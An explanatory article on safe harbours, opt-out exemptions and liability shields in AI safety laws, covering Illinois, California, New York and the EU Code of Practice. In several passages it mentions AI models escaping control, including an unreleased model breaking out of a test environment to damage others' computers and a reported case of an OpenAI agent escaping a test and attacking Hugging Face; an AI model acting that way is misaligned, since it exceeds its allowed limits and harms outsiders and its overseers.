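# Safe harbours and opt-out exemptions in AI safety law: which firms take them and how the reward is set

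## What are safe harbours and opt-out exemptions, and why does it matter who takes them?

A safe harbour is a rule that treats a firm as compliant with the law, or shields it from liability, if the firm does specified things. An opt-out exemption lets a firm out of a legal duty on stated conditions, usually that it accepts another set of rules. Tax, securities and workplace law already use both, and legislators have begun to write them into AI safety laws. Firms choose whether to use them.

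One example is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. From 2028 a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it has done so. Section 17 lets a developer declare that it will follow a federal rule instead, if that rule covers the same ground in a substantially equivalent way and a state agency has listed it. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal rule, and treats any failure to meet that rule as a violation of the state Act. The developer can later withdraw its declaration. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), described a qualifying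 federal rule as only a possibility, so no developer faced this choice in July 2026.

### The four parts

Every scheme of this kind has four parts. The default obligation is the duty, charge or liability a firm faces unless it qualifies for an exemption. In Illinois it is the framework, the reports and the audit. The alternative standard is what the firm must meet instead, which in Illinois is the federal rule. The reward is what the firm gains by switching. In Illinois that is one set of paperwork instead of two, but it can also be money or protection from lawsuits. The check is how somebody finds out whether the firm meets the alternative standard.

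A firm that looks only at cost will take the route when

A + K − R < D,

where D is what the default obligation costs it (including the fines and damages it expects to pay), A is the cost of meeting the alternative standard, K is the cost of going through the check, and R is any further reward, such as a rebate. All four differ from firm to firm, which will matter a good deal below.

If the default obligation is weak, D is small and the firm has little to escape. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, imposed a duty of reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, and gave firms defences against the charge of having broken the Act. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) recounts that the state replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect, with a law that dropped both the duty and the defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI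 Regulation* describes the loss of the defences as less significant than it appears. Firms no longer need them because the duty is gone too.

If the alternative standard is weak, the state has lowered its requirements for any firm that asks. If the reward is too small, firms won't opt in. If it is too large, much of it becomes windfall, the part of a reward that a firm gets without changing its behaviour. If the check is weak, a firm can collect the reward just by declaring that it meets the standard. This last failure is the hardest to notice from outside, because the list of participants looks the same whether or not they meet the standard. Even a real check may cover less than its name suggests. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, points out that the Illinois audit tests whether a developer followed its own processes, not whether its models are safe.

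### What a developer would be relieved of

The main AI safety laws impose very similar default duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and report serious incidents. The state laws define a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help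 with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires their developers to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks (including harmful manipulation), keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents.

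| Law | Duties apply from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | 72 hours | Yes |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under the EU's Code of Practice | No |

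All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours where an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The fines for breaking the state laws are small relative to the revenue of the firms they cover. California caps the fine at $1 million per violation; New York and Illinois cap it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just over the revenue line, a first fine comes to at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers the share is negligible. A firm that cared only about fines would not make much effort to escape these duties. Reputation and the cost of compliance probably matter more.

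All three state laws also leave other legal duties and remedies unchanged. A developer that complied with the Illinois law by following a federal rule would gain no new protection from lawsuits over harm its model caused.

### Six kinds of relief

That last point separates the kinds of relief that firms want a little from those they want a great deal. Firms want deemed compliance least, since it leaves them subject to the law but lets them satisfy it in another way. SB 53 contains a very small example. A developer meets its duty to publish a transparency report if it includes the required information about a new model in a larger document, such as the model card it would have published anyway, so it doesn't have to write the same thing twice.

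An opt-out exemption is worth more, because the firm moves to another regime's rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a bill separate from SB 315, would count a developer that has already written a comparable safety protocol as meeting some of its requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules or signed a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. The provision also uses the word "deemed", and the line between an opt-out exemption and deemed compliance is not sharp, but the practical difference is whose rules the firm follows afterwards.

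Firms don't have to do anything in return for a threshold exemption. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million need not publish a framework in any of the three states, and it need not apply for the exemption or prove anything beyond its size. This is better for exempt firms than an opt-out, but a firm above the threshold can get the exemption only by becoming smaller.

These three can save a firm at most the cost of complying plus some modest fines. Protection from lawsuits can save it far more, because the catastrophes that the state laws describe start at a billion dollars of damage, and a court could order a developer to pay for one.

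An affirmative defence is the mildest protection of this sort. A firm that is sued escapes liability if it proves that it took certain steps. Colorado's 2024 Act gave firms this defence against the state's attorney general. The law that replaced it instead gives them a right to cure, which means 60 days to fix a violation, according to Byte Back (2026). A rebuttable presumption moves the burden of proof to the other side. Under the May 2025 version of California's SB 813, a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a designated private body had certified it, and an injured person would have had to show otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This is a considerable advantage, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it built and tested a model.

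Full immunity bars a claim before its merits are argued. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harms from a certified AI model or application. Lawyers at Pillsbury described the early bill as an affirmative defence, which suggests how easy it is to confuse these categories in a real bill. Little more than a month later, the bill offered a presumption instead of immunity. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems against safety standards.

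The ranking is rough because a broad defence can be worth more than a narrow immunity. None of the three is worth much to a firm that does not expect to lose in court.

### Why legislators offer a way out

Legislators hesitate to impose the default obligation on everyone partly because they do not know what the right standard is. Analysts for the California Legislature observed that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and instead asks developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Legislators are also unsure whether to require outside audits. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York's removed theirs after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement. Given this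 disagreement, a clause that accepts another body's answer is an easy way for a legislature to limit the risk of choosing the wrong rule.

Duplicate rules are another reason to offer these exemptions. From January 2027, one serious incident can oblige a developer to report to California within 15 days, to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and to the EU's AI Office on a timetable that depends on the harm. The public loses little if regulators accept one report in place of several, provided that the report is as good and reaches someone who will act on it. How much this saves the developer is less clear. Latham & Watkins expect compliance programmes built for California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit, which is the large new cost. The reward in the Illinois scheme is small by design, because a federal rule qualifies only if it requires a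 substantially equivalent or stricter audit.

The third motive is political, and it may be the strongest. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, then signed SB 53, a much lighter bill, a year later. CSIS finds that in other states, too, the most demanding bills failed, and the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. The federal government wants a national law that overrides state AI laws, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them. A state that promises to accept an equivalent federal rule can answer the complaint that developers face a patchwork of laws.

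Some developers now support laws of this type. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Such an endorsement is hard to interpret, because the firm may want the whole industry to be safer, or the law may require only what the firm was already doing.

### Selection

The same ambiguity affects every scheme that firms can choose to join. The firms that joined were different from those that did not, even before the scheme existed, which statisticians call selection. A good safety record among participants therefore does not show that the scheme made anyone safer.

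Suppose five careful developers have one serious incident a year each, and five others have four each. A state offers relief to any developer that passes a certain audit, which the careful five could already pass, and only they join. A year later, the governor can truthfully announce that participants have 75% fewer incidents than other developers, but the total is still 25 a year, as it was before the scheme. In terms of the inequality above, A was close to zero for the careful firms because they already met the alternative standard, so even a small reward persuaded them to join, and all of it was windfall.

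Selection can also hide a scheme's success. Suppose the relief instead attracts the five developers with the bad record, because the default obligation would have exposed them to awkward scrutiny, and the alternative standard cuts each one's incidents from four a year to three. The scheme has prevented five incidents a year, but its participants still look three times as dangerous as everyone else.

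We have reason to expect this kind of selection in AI. When California passed SB 53, its legislature found that safety frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. New York's law contains almost the same finding. A route whose main condition is a published framework would therefore require little extra work from firms that already had one, and much more from a firm starting from nothing. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, while Meta declined to sign the Code and must show compliance by other means, according to METR. If Meta's models later caused more or less trouble than the others, that would be weak evidence about the Code's effects. Meta may differ from the signatories in its products, legal strategy or appetite for risk, and there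 are too few frontier companies for such differences to average out.

To judge a safe harbour or exemption, a regulator needs to estimate what the same firms would have done without it and to know why they joined. Some firms join because they gain without changing what they do, which economists call selection on levels. Others join because they can change at low cost, which is called selection on slopes. A regulator who looks only at the list of participants cannot tell the two groups apart.

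## Which AI laws let a developer comply by meeting a different standard?

California, New York and Illinois each let a frontier developer satisfy part or all of the state's safety law by following a federal rule instead. The European Union's AI Act sets duties in general terms and lets a developer choose how to show that it has met them. Most large Western developers have chosen to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act also contains two exemptions that a firm can claim without asking a regulator first.

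### The federal route in three states

Section 17 of Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard only after the state's emergency management agency has listed one or more qualifying federal laws, regulations or guidance documents on its website. To qualify, the federal rule must require incident reporting at least as strict as Illinois's, though the reports need not go to Illinois. It must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act, and it must require large developers to undergo independent audits of both their risk assessments and their incident reporting. This audit requirement is slightly broader than the state's own, which covers safety frameworks and published reports but not the duty to report incidents.

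Once the agency has listed a federal rule, a developer can declare that it will rely on that rule. The Act does not require the agency to approve the declaration. From then on, Illinois judges the developer by the federal rule, even where that rule is stricter than the state's own.

A developer that declares for the federal route must meet the federal rule even where it is stricter than Illinois's own. Suppose a future federal rule gave developers 48 hours to report a serious incident. A developer that had declared for the federal route and reported after 60 hours would have broken the Illinois Act, even though it met Illinois's 72-hour deadline.

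It is less clear whether the attorney general could seek a fine against that developer. The Act lists the failures that can lead to a fine, and failing to meet a federal rule is not one of them. The closest listed failure is not reporting an incident as Section 15 requires, but this developer did report within Section 15's deadline. California and New York mostly avoid this problem because they put the federal route in the same section as the reporting duty, and their fines cover any failure to report as that section requires.

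The scope of the relief is also open to argument. Illinois's Act protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to file ownership details, but the conditions a federal rule must meet cover neither subject. Read literally, the Act would treat a developer that met the federal rule as complying with all of its requirements, including the whistleblower duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which meeting the federal rule satisfies only the corresponding requirements of the state Act. The narrower reading seems more likely to win in court, because a legislature that insisted on an equivalent audit is unlikely to have meant to give up whistleblower protection as a side effect.

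The other two states, California and New York, offer much less. Their routes cover only incident reporting, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that compared the three states. A developer that used them would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under state law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a federal rule | Agency may | Agency may | Agency must, if one qualifies |
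| What the federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The Act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal rule |
| Federal rule must require outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| Developer must copy federal incident reports to the state | No | Yes | No |
| If the federal rule stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the listing | Agency must revoke the listing | Agency must update its guidance |

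Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services "may" list a federal rule, so it can decline to list one that meets every condition (text reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate gave its regulator the same discretion. Illinois developers have a stronger claim to this way of complying, if a suitable rule exists.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's mechanism as mirroring California's. The structure is the same, but a New York developer that reports to a federal agency must also send the same report to the state at the same time. California and Illinois don't require this, so they might learn of an incident only if the federal agency passed it on. Both states must publish yearly summaries of the incidents that their own officials have reviewed. If half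 the developers moved to the federal route, those summaries could show fewer incidents even though nothing had become safer.

The practical effect of these provisions depends on federal policy. Wilson Sonsini describes the executive order of June 2026 on AI innovation and security as consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary engagement with developers. A voluntary scheme could still qualify in California and New York, where a federal guidance document need only state standards for incident reporting. A developer that declared its reliance on voluntary guidance would make it binding on itself, because failing to follow it would then break state law. Illinois would be much harder to satisfy, because its clause needs a federal document that requires outside audits, and this administration has shown little interest in such requirements.

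Whether the federal rule is compulsory also affects who would opt in. If it were compulsory, every developer would already be paying to meet it, so the extra cost of the alternative standard (A in the inequality above) would be close to zero. Nearly all would declare and save some paperwork, and the state would learn nothing about them from their declarations. If the rule were voluntary, developers whose practices already matched it could join at little cost while others would have to change, so the participants would again be a selected group.

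### The European route

The EU built its alternative into the main law. Article 55 of the AI Act sets four duties for the largest general-purpose models (evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security) but does not specify how to carry them out. A developer can meet these duties in one of three ways.

A developer can show that it complies with Article 55 of the EU AI Act in three ways. It can follow the Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025 and which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It can comply with a European harmonised standard, once one covers the Article 55 duties. These are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Or it can use another method, in which case it "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (Article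 55, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for the staff of AI companies by Kodama and Chen, 2026).

Harmonised standards and the Code have different legal effects. Under Article 55, a harmonised standard gives a "presumption of conformity" for the duties it covers, so regulators start by assuming that a developer who follows it has complied. The Code has a weaker effect, in that a developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a standard is published. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "presumption of conformity" for the Code as well, which overstates what the Act promises but fairly describes how a regulator is likely to behave.

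A developer must meet the four duties under all three options. In the inequality, D is therefore only the cost of proving compliance in one's own way, which a developer avoids by signing the Code.

Not signing the Code can still be a considerable burden. According to the Commission's guidelines, a developer that has not signed should explain how its measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with those in the Code. A developer that does this has to study the Code even though it hasn't signed it. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) will know less about how the developer works. According to CSET, signers get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

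Developers may also sign the EU code of practice to save money. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signers were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million, so even a 1% discount on the largest possible fine would save €6 million, which is more than an entire first fine under any of the American state laws.

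### What signing costs

In return, the safety chapter requires a signer to write a safety framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The framework must divide risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the signer's models have not yet reached, and estimate when they will reach it. The signer must finish the framework within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model is large enough to qualify, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release, the signer must also complete a full risk assessment and submit a report on the model. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for dangerous abilities that its tests may have missed.

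A signer must also generally bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The time this takes may be the largest burden on the list, because a rival can release a better model in any given week, though a developer can run much of the testing alongside its other preparations.

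CSET found the chapter far more rigorous than what companies were doing in July 2025. Recent assessments had shown that almost no developer had defined how much risk it would accept, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. So even a developer with a published framework had to do more work to earn the reward for signing.

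Two features make the chapter less demanding for signers. Each signer decides what level of risk is acceptable, so a developer can meet the chapter's procedural demands and still set a lenient limit. But it has to set the limit in advance, which makes it harder to relax if a finished model exceeds it. The chapter also requires little publication, so the public mostly cannot see whether a signer has kept its commitments, although the AI Office can. A signer has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only if a model could pose more risk than others on the EU market and the summary is necessary to assess or reduce that risk.

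### Who signed, and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The European Commission's September 2026 list has 21 full signatories, including those six companies and Anthropic. An earlier Commission list included a company called Accexible, which the later one omits.

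xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that the company accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". For transparency and copyright, xAI therefore has to prove compliance some other way. Meta signed nothing. It objected that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. TechInformed also noticed that no China-based developer was on the first list, and the September 2026 version does not include any of the best-known Chinese developers either.

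The reasons companies give in public may not be their real ones. Bertuzzi reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. If that was even partly right, some firms signed to avoid trouble with a regulator rather than because they thought the Code's methods were good.

Companies that sign can still face scrutiny from the regulator. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and by mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, how they contain and test their models. Under the guidelines, non-signers may face more questions, but a serious concern about a company will probably matter more than whether it has signed.

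### What the list reveals about selection

The number of signatories is a poor guide to the Code's effect on dangerous models. The safety chapter's duties apply only to developers of the largest models, and many of the smaller signatories probably train nothing of that size, so they can promise to follow the chapter without having to do anything. If 20 more such companies signed, the list would nearly double without reducing the risk from the largest models.

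xAI's choice is more informative, because the same company accepted one chapter and refused two. The safety chapter is by far the longest, and a company that wanted to avoid work would have been expected to refuse it first. xAI evidently minded the transparency and copyright rules more. Meta's refusal is harder to read, since a company that rejects all three chapters may object strongly to only one. It would be a mistake to treat Meta as having rejected the EU's approach to safety when its quarrel might have been mainly with copyright.

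We guess that a developer whose safety process already resembles the Code saves effort by signing. One that works differently would have to rebuild its process, and might find it easier to explain itself to the AI Office. This would be selection on levels, and it would occur even if both developers were equally safe. There are so few frontier developers that we cannot confirm this guess from the list.

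Incident figures will not settle the matter either, even if they become public. If the AI Office asks non-signers for more information and runs more evaluations of their models, it will find more problems with those models. Meta could then look worse than OpenAI only because officials had examined its models more closely.

A regulator would do better to follow each signer over time. It could check, for example, whether companies that had no defined risk limits in July 2025 have them now, and whether they have ever delayed a release because of one. Even this would not isolate the Code's effect, because the AI Act's duties began to apply within weeks of the Code's publication and SB 53's followed in January 2026. A company that improved might have been responding to either law. Comparing the signers with Meta, which did not sign, would help. If Meta made the same changes, the Code probably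 added little to the effect of the AI Act.

### Exemptions that firms claim for themselves

Firms that sign the Code or declare that they will follow a federal rule tell a regulator which standard they intend to meet. But under other parts of the AI Act, a firm can decide for itself that the stricter rules do not apply to it.

One such provision in the EU AI Act applies to finished products rather than general-purpose models. The Act puts strict duties on AI systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions without replacing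 human review, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies.

A tool that sorts job applications into folders by language would probably qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to perform would not. Many products fall between the two, and the provider makes the first judgement about them. Under the 2024 text, it has to record its reasoning before it sells the system, enter the system in an EU database, and show its reasoning to a national authority on request, but it doesn't need approval in advance. Because a memo and a database entry are enough to avoid the full set of high-risk duties, a provider with a borderline product has a strong incentive to resolve its doubts in its own favour. Registration at least gives authorities a list of claims to check, although the list will not include providers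 that misjudged their systems and never registered them.

Use of the research exemption is even harder to trace, because a company can rely on it without declaring, registering or proving anything. Article 3(63) of the Act excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In an article on the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought an exemption for research put the testing of models beyond the law's reach. On that view, a model that a company is still testing is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model, so the duties in Article 55 do not apply to it, whatever it does during the tests.

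The wording supports the argument, but the argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. Much of what the Code requires has to happen before a model reaches the market, including the risk assessment, the model report and the work of outside evaluators. If the law did not apply to a model until its release, it would be strange for the Commission to accept a Code with those requirements as a way of complying with it. One possible answer is that a developer must do this work only because it goes on to release the model. The exemption would then protect mainly models that a company never releases, such as an experimental system that it abandons or keeps for its own researchers. Those models can still do harm, for example by breaking out of a test environment and damaging other people's computers.

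A developer could not make the same argument in the American states. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all cover developers that have only started to train a frontier model. All three also require regular summaries of internal risk, which can cover unreleased models. New York exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research, along with Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, but a commercial developer cannot claim that exemption by calling its work research.

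## Which AI laws and proposals give certified developers protection from liability?

California came closest to protecting certified AI developers from lawsuits. As written in March 2025, its SB 813 would have barred almost every claim over injury or property damage caused by a certified model, but the law Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 only makes an audit relevant evidence in court. Illinois legislators proposed a liability shield that required no certificate, and Texas gives firms a narrow defence against its attorney general. In November 2026, a White House task force advised agencies to be more lenient with companies after cyberattacks.

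### Ball's bargain

Policy researcher Dean Ball made the most detailed case for protecting certified developers from liability in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed that a legislature set up a commission to license private regulators, each of which would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. Signing up with a regulator would be voluntary. If a developer signed up and passed a yearly audit, nobody could sue it in tort (the law on wrongfully caused injury or loss) over harm from other people's misuse of its models. For example, fraud victims could still sue the fraudster, but not the certified developer whose model wrote the emails.

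The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example is a model that escapes from its test environment and commits wrongs against outsiders. In a similar case in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Under Ball's scheme, OpenAI would not have been protected from a claim by Hugging Face, even with a certificate. Developers would also still have duties under other statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights law.

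A developer could lose its protection in three ways. A court would refuse protection to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw the certificate of a developer that broke its standards. The commission could also revoke the licence of a private body it found to have been negligent, for instance by ignoring a client's violations, and every developer that body had certified would lose protection at once.

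Ball included this collective penalty to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator. Suppose companies A and B both use a regulator known to be lax, and B's model causes major harm. The commission can then revoke the regulator's licence, which exposes A to lawsuits even though it did nothing wrong. This risk gives A a reason to choose a stricter regulator.

### Why not leave it to the courts?

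Ball accepts that tort law suits many harms from AI products, but he objects to using it against developers for their customers' misuse. Phone companies don't pay the victims of phone fraud, and power companies don't pay for crimes that customers commit with electricity. Ball argues that frontier AI is similar, with so many uses that a developer can't be held responsible for all of them. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A developer of human-level intelligence could in some sense foresee almost anything, because people use intelligence in everything they do.

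Ball also expects lawsuits to hit the wrong firms. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone it harmed would probably sue Anthropic, the easiest target, however small Anthropic's part had been. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would fare worst, because a court could always find that a closed model would have been safer. Judges and juries without technical training would write the first standards of care, in whatever order cases reached them. Ball thinks one bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month, which he considers a serious loss in a race with China.

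Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines.

The comparison with electricity is the weakest part of this case, because an AI developer can often see what a customer asks its model to do and refuse, while a power company cannot tell how a customer uses the current. Ball himself lists monitoring use for illicit requests among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. If the developer can prevent some misuse cheaply, making it pay for that misuse gives it a reason to do so. Ball's argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers usually can't monitor use.

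The vaccine programme pays victims without a lawsuit, but Ball's outline contains no compensation fund. A person harmed through an ordinary lapse by a certified developer would have to recover the money from whoever misused the model, who may be untraceable or unable to pay.

Ball expects certification to prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits does, and he treats the voluntary design as a test of this, since firms that prefer the courts can stay out. But the people who might be harmed have no part in that choice, so high participation would show only that developers liked the terms.

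Ball also offers weaker versions of the proposal. One would limit the full shield to incidents below a fixed size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that size, developers would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. With that ceiling, the shield would not cover the billion-dollar catastrophes that the state safety laws address. Another would replace the shield with a presumption against all tort claims. Ball concedes that some firms might then decline to join.

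### SB 813 as immunity

Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813, although Ball's paper gives only his own views. The bill borrowed the general structure of private bodies working under a public licence, and called these bodies multistakeholder regulatory organisations. The attorney general would designate them for three-year terms. Fathom told legislators that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify, and counted itself among them.

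The March 2025 version was much broader than Ball's proposal. It shielded any defendant, including companies that built a certified model into their own products, from liability for injuries and property damage caused by the model, whether or not anyone had misused it. It excluded only intentional misconduct, whereas Ball would have withdrawn protection for recklessness and gross negligence.

This was formally an affirmative defence, but the defendant had to prove only that the model was certified at the time of the injury. The result was near-total immunity, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. In its example, a company buys certified software for driverless cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family can sue neither the company nor the developer.

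The committee worried mainly that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, because certification already protected it. A company using the model might even prefer not to look, since knowledge of a danger could later help to prove intent. Competing private certifiers would also be tempted to lower their standards to win clients.

Ball's proposal partly addresses these points. Yearly audits and the loss of protection for gross negligence would give a developer some reason to stay careful. But ordinary negligence, such as forgetting to run a test that a careful firm would have run, would have no consequence unless an auditor noticed. The collective penalty deals with lenient regulators more directly, but the commission might be afraid to use it. There are few frontier developers, and if one private body certified most of them, revoking its licence would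 expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the penalty blunt and wants it kept for serious misconduct.

Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the California proposal. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet, a trade association, wanted the state to use established international standards bodies. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good industry standard, and that a developer certified under bad standards did not deserve protection.

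### From immunity to evidence

In response to these concerns, Senator McNerney gave up the immunity at the committee's hearing in April 2025 and accepted a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. He also agreed that the private bodies would certify individual models instead of whole companies, and that the attorney general would write minimum requirements and rules on conflicts of interest. The presumption covered only developers, so companies that used the models lost their protection. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0.

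The presumption was fairly easy to defeat. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's description of the May 2025 text, an injured person could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Injured people have to produce evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case anyway, so the presumption would have helped a developer most when the injured person had no inside evidence and had to ask the court to infer carelessness from the accident itself.

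Later amendments dropped even the presumption. They also replaced the attorney general's role with a state commission and renamed the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). By June 2026 the bill had two tiers of voluntary standards, one for compliance with state law and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. A developer that met the advanced standard would gain a credible way to show customers that its system was safer, but no legal protection. A year earlier, the Judiciary Committee had suggested that this kind of trust might be a sufficient reward.

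An amendment on 1 July 2026 restored a much weaker provision on lawsuits to the bill. Under the amendment, which McNerney accepted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an audit that followed a published standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system. The committee's analysis attributes the amendment to feedback from unnamed stakeholders. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the two tiers of standards. The Chamber of Commerce had complained that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI.

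The signed text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), keeps the clause on lawsuits. It lets the state's Government Operations Agency choose the IVOs and does not require anyone to use one. The rule for lawsuits is therefore close to what the Consumer Attorneys described as existing law when they argued against the bill in 2025.

A made-up example shows how much the reward shrank. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of facing a $2 billion claim and would lose half of such cases, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. Immunity would save it the whole $10 million. A presumption that cut its chance of losing from 50% to 40% would save it $2 million. If an audit admitted only as evidence cut the chance to 48%, it would save $400,000. An audit that cost $1 million a year would be worth buying for either of the first two rewards but not for the third. A shield is worth most to risky firms,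 because a developer with a 5% chance of such a claim would save five times as much in each case.

### Can a voluntary audit become compulsory in practice?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI, thought the remaining clause was still too strong. In a letter of 25 August 2026, it welcomed the previous day's amendments but continued to oppose the bill, warning that voluntary audits could become "a de facto expectation". If judges must treat an audit as relevant, companies may buy one mainly to have something to show in court.

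Developers would feel pressure to get audits because, once several had them, a lawyer suing one without could ask why it had chosen not to get one. The Alliance wanted the law to state that neither the lack of an audit nor a failure to follow an identified standard could by itself establish negligence. Under the signed law, failing to meet a standard cannot by itself make a company liable, but nothing prevents a court from weighing a missing audit along with other evidence.

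Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the law. A liability shield rewards developers that get certified, whereas an expectation of certification puts pressure on those that don't, including developers that would never have volunteered, without taking away anyone's right to sue. The expectation might be better for safety, provided that the audits are good.

The clause makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant, which, read literally, would include an audit with poor results. A sensible court would ask what the auditor found, and a report that the developer had ignored could then do it more harm than having no report. Firms therefore have a reason to buy an audit if they expect good results and to avoid one if they expect bad results.

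The Alliance also complained that the law leaves unclear which audits count. The clause applies to audits that follow a standard "identified" under the law, but the law doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how a court can tell whether it fits the system being audited. The August amendments made this worse by removing the provisions for the state to write its own standards. Until the agency settles the matter, developers cannot be sure that any audit they buy will qualify.

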